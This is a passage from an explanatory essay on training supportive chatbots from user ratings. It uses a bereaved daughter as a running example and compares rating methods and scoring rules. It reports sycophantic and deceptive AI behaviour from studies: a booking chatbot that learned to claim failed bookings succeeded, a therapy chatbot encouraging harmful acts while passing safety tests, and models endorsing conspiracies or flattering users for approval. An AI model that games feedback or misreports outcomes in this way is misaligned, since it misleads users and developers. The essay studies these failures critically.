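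They also don't ask whether the chatbot is honest about itself. The researchers count a supporter's story about a similar experience as a form of deep empathy, but a chatbot that tells such a story has made it up. One of their examples is about crying under a quilt in the last year of school.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made the simulated users harder to please. These users responded well to 33% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the original users. Chatbots trained on the harder users did worse, even when they were also tested on harder users. In that test, the versions with written thinking scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for their counterparts trained on the original users. The researchers suggest that a weak chatbot gets too little positive feedback from demanding users to learn much. That is plausible, but a developer who cares only about the final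 score would then have a reason to train on simulated users who are easily pleased.

Simulated users can react to thousands of replies without exposing a bereaved person to a half-trained chatbot, and the developer knows what each one is meant to want. But a simulated user has no distress to relieve, so its emotion score only predicts how a person like the character would feel. The score can never be a constitutive rating, even of comfort. It also stops when the conversation does, so it can't show whether the bereaved person later slept or opened the hospital's letters.

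### Better ways to ask

Developers could collect more informative ratings in several ways:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about comfort, understanding and accuracy | That the user felt calmer but doubted the advice | A slightly longer form | Mistakes the user can't detect |
| Delayed ratings | Advice the user came to regret | Many users won't answer | False beliefs that nobody has corrected |
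| Informed ratings, given after the user learns what the reply left out | Comfort she would have refused had she known | Someone has to find the facts, and they may upset her | Facts that nobody has found |
| Outside judges | False or unfounded claims | Experts' time and users' privacy | How the reply felt |
| Outcome measures | Distress that isn't easing | Long follow-up | Which reply made the difference |

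Separate questions are easy to add, so there is little reason not to ask them, but they don't guarantee separate judgements. Therapy clients gave much the same answer to eight different questions about satisfaction. The main advantage of separate questions is that the developer can use each answer differently. If the daughter says that she feels calmer and that reply A was accurate, the developer can count the first answer as comfort and ignore the second, because she has no way of knowing whether the reply was accurate. The form should let her answer "I can't tell".

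Delayed ratings would reveal only some mistakes. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, some users sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and soon regretted it, often because it didn't sound like them. A rating a week later would have recorded that regret. But most of the users who came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed still believed them, so a delay would not have lowered their ratings. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but users can also stay satisfied with a conversation that left them with a false belief.

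Informed ratings are meant for cases like reply A, where the daughter may never discover the problem. A researcher could explain that nobody knows whether an earlier hospital visit would have saved her father, then ask whether she would still have wanted that reply. This applies Sumner's view by asking for her opinion once she has the facts she cares about. Asking her in the week of the funeral would be cruel. Researchers could instead ask people whose own loss was some years ago, but those people would be judging what might comfort her rather than reporting their own comfort.

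In another setting Williams and colleagues tested, a chatbot tried to book a flight, got an error the user couldn't see, and learned to say the booking had succeeded. If the user had seen the error before rating the chatbot, they would presumably have rated it lower for lying.

The same researchers also used another language model as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably prevent it. The booking chatbot, for example, stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data worked even less well. The therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful acts, but its improved scores on standard safety tests made it look safer than it was.

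Human experts might notice more, but they would have to read people's most private conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using a model, and more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's. That standard is fairly loose because there were only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of three of them.

Outcome measures come closest to what a developer should want to know, but a single reply is one small influence among many on how someone feels a month later. Researchers would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot. If only a third of users answered the follow-up, they would need to recruit about 4,700 per version. A large company could easily do that to compare two versions, but not to compare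 each pair of replies. Outcome monitoring in therapy also showed that a person can have a good symptom score even after abandoning a goal.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on longer-term outcomes. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. A developer would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how much users later regret them, which requires contacting users again. The first two are easier to use in training, but a chatbot could learn to produce the features, or to get a favorable prediction, without helping anyone.

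### Three replies and three rules

Even with perfect answers to every question, a developer would still have to decide how to combine them. Here are invented scores, from 0 to 10, for the three replies to the bereaved daughter:

| | Reply A (nothing she did mattered) | Reply B (there may be no answer) | Reply C (survival statistics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort tonight | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 8 | 9 |
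| Her endorsement a month later | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Accuracy here includes not claiming more than the speaker knows, so reply A scores badly even if its claim is true. Reply B loses a little on accuracy because it says the daughter acted on what she knew, and a chatbot has only her word for that.

Now apply three rules:

- **One overall rating.** She can't check the replies that night, so assume her rating is simply her comfort. Reply A wins by 8 points to 7.
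- **A weighted sum.** Give comfort half the weight, accuracy a fifth and later endorsement the remaining three tenths. Reply B wins with 7.5, ahead of reply A with 5.6 and reply C with 3.2.
- **Comfort above a floor.** Exclude any reply that scores below 7 for accuracy, then choose the most comforting of the rest. Reply B wins again, because reply A is out and reply C comforts her very little.

Reply B wins under both the weighted sum and the floor rule, but the two methods may give different results once training begins. Suppose the chatbot produces a more persuasive version of reply A, with invented details about the father's illness. It gets 10 for comfort, still 2 for accuracy, and 8 for later endorsement because she never finds out that the details are false. Its weighted score of 7.8 narrowly beats reply B's. In a weighted sum, enough comfort can make up for a falsehood, and training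 will favor replies that exploit this. Under the floor rule, the new reply is rejected however comforting it is.

The accuracy floor has problems too. If the developer sets it at 9, it also excludes reply B, and the daughter gets a list of statistics. If the chatbot has written only replies A and C, even a floor of 7 leaves only the statistics, though the chatbot would do better to write another reply. The rule also depends on someone judging accuracy well. A floor just high enough to exclude unfounded claims still seems the best of the three rules for a question like hers, where a wrong answer could shape what she believes about her father's death for years. When a user only wants to complain about a long day, there may be hardly any facts to get wrong, and the choice of reply can rest almost entirely on comfort.

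### What developers say about comfort, honesty and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers now often use such documents to generate training data, so the documents affect training as well as public relations.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy and includes honesty and transparency among its principles. The company wants ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, but acknowledged after the GPT-4o update that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. It said it had been researching whether users depend on ChatGPT emotionally, but had not yet made this part of its pre-release checks. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when users like the model.

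That promise directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps it, because they rarely hear about a release that never happened.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* summarises Anthropic's published advice for users, which lists six circumstances in which sycophancy is more likely, including long conversations, high emotional stakes and requests for validation. To reduce it, Anthropic suggests that users phrase questions neutrally, check other sources, ask for accuracy or start a new conversation. Anthropic also recommends that users talk to someone they trust, which might reduce their reliance on the chatbot.

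This is sound advice for someone checking a business plan, but the daughter is seeking validation on a question with high emotional stakes, and she is unlikely to rephrase it neutrally late at night. If she could calmly compare several sources, she would need less comfort. A chatbot that works well only for calm users will fail many of the people who come to it for support, so most of the responsibility has to stay with the developer.

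Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being, which users could turn on. In this mode, the chatbot would look for patterns over time. In their example, a user keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything, and the chatbot keeps answering that the love interest is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable, but after several weeks the user may be putting off an honest look at the situation. A chatbot in this mode could point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different kind of conversation.

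The researchers consider the objection that follow-up questions about people's lives could be unreliable and invade their privacy, so they would keep the questions few and voluntary. They also consider the objection that a mode aimed at well-being could impose its designers' values. Users could overrule the chatbot, but the researchers concede that the names of the modes and the default setting would still influence people.

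Another weakness of a voluntary mode is that the people who most need a chatbot to disagree with them may be the least likely to switch it on. In one earlier experiment, more than half the participants preferred to continue with the chatbot that agreed with them. But making the mode compulsory would be worse, because it would force coaching on people who wanted company. Developers could at least tell users what each mode is optimised for, as the paper suggests.

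### The case for affirming chatbots

Many users would object to much of this. The study that summarises Anthropic's advice analysed 3,600 posts about sycophancy and similar behaviour, and about 140,000 comments, from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. About 10% of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and 9.5% expressed serious concern. These shares are rough because the researchers estimated them by counting words, but they suggest that the forum was about evenly divided.

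People who defended ChatGPT's affirmation had often been through trauma, had low self-esteem or had few people to talk to. They said it had helped them criticise themselves less, get through a crisis or recognise that someone was abusing them, and some said it had saved their lives. One, who said they worked in mental health, argued that the chatbot recognised particular things people had done, such as finding the courage to ask for help, and didn't just call them wonderful. Another cited Carl Rogers's principle of unconditional positive regard.

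Rogers only partly supports them. A therapist can accept a client unconditionally without endorsing all her beliefs, and Rogers also wanted therapists to be genuine. Sharma and colleagues cite Rogers too, for the view that people should discover their own values instead of adopting someone else's. A chatbot that tells the daughter she is a good person and that her decision was certainly harmless goes beyond unconditional positive regard.

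The users' stronger argument, though they don't put it quite this way, is that not all affirmation is sycophantic. Someone who has heard for years that she is worthless may deserve a lot of it. A chatbot that tells her it took courage to leave may be correcting a false belief. Training the chatbot to affirm everyone less would make it less accurate about her.

This also complicates the evidence from Claude. One pattern that worried Sharma and colleagues was Claude calling users' partners abusive and telling users they deserved better. They had good reason to worry, because Claude had heard only one side. But some of those partners must have been abusive. In those cases Claude was right, and a thumbs-up may have come from a user who had finally recognised the abuse. The researchers could not tell these users from those whom Claude had turned against a decent partner.

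Testimony from grateful users has the same weaknesses as any rating. People harmed by affirmation may not realise it, and those who do may have left the forum. Some who stayed described harm. One user with health anxiety said ChatGPT gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, which made the anxiety worse. Another abandoned a project after realising that ChatGPT had only been flattering them about the project's chances.

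These groups mostly want different things, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them. The person who left an abusive partner wanted someone to take her seriously, and the person with the failed project needed an honest opinion of it. A chatbot could be generous about people's effort and feelings and strict about their plans and factual claims. Taking a user seriously and judging the facts would still be hard to separate in some cases, such as when she asks whether her partner is abusive. The chatbot could tell her that what she describes sounds frightening, explain which parts of it are warning signs of abuse, and say that it has heard only her account.
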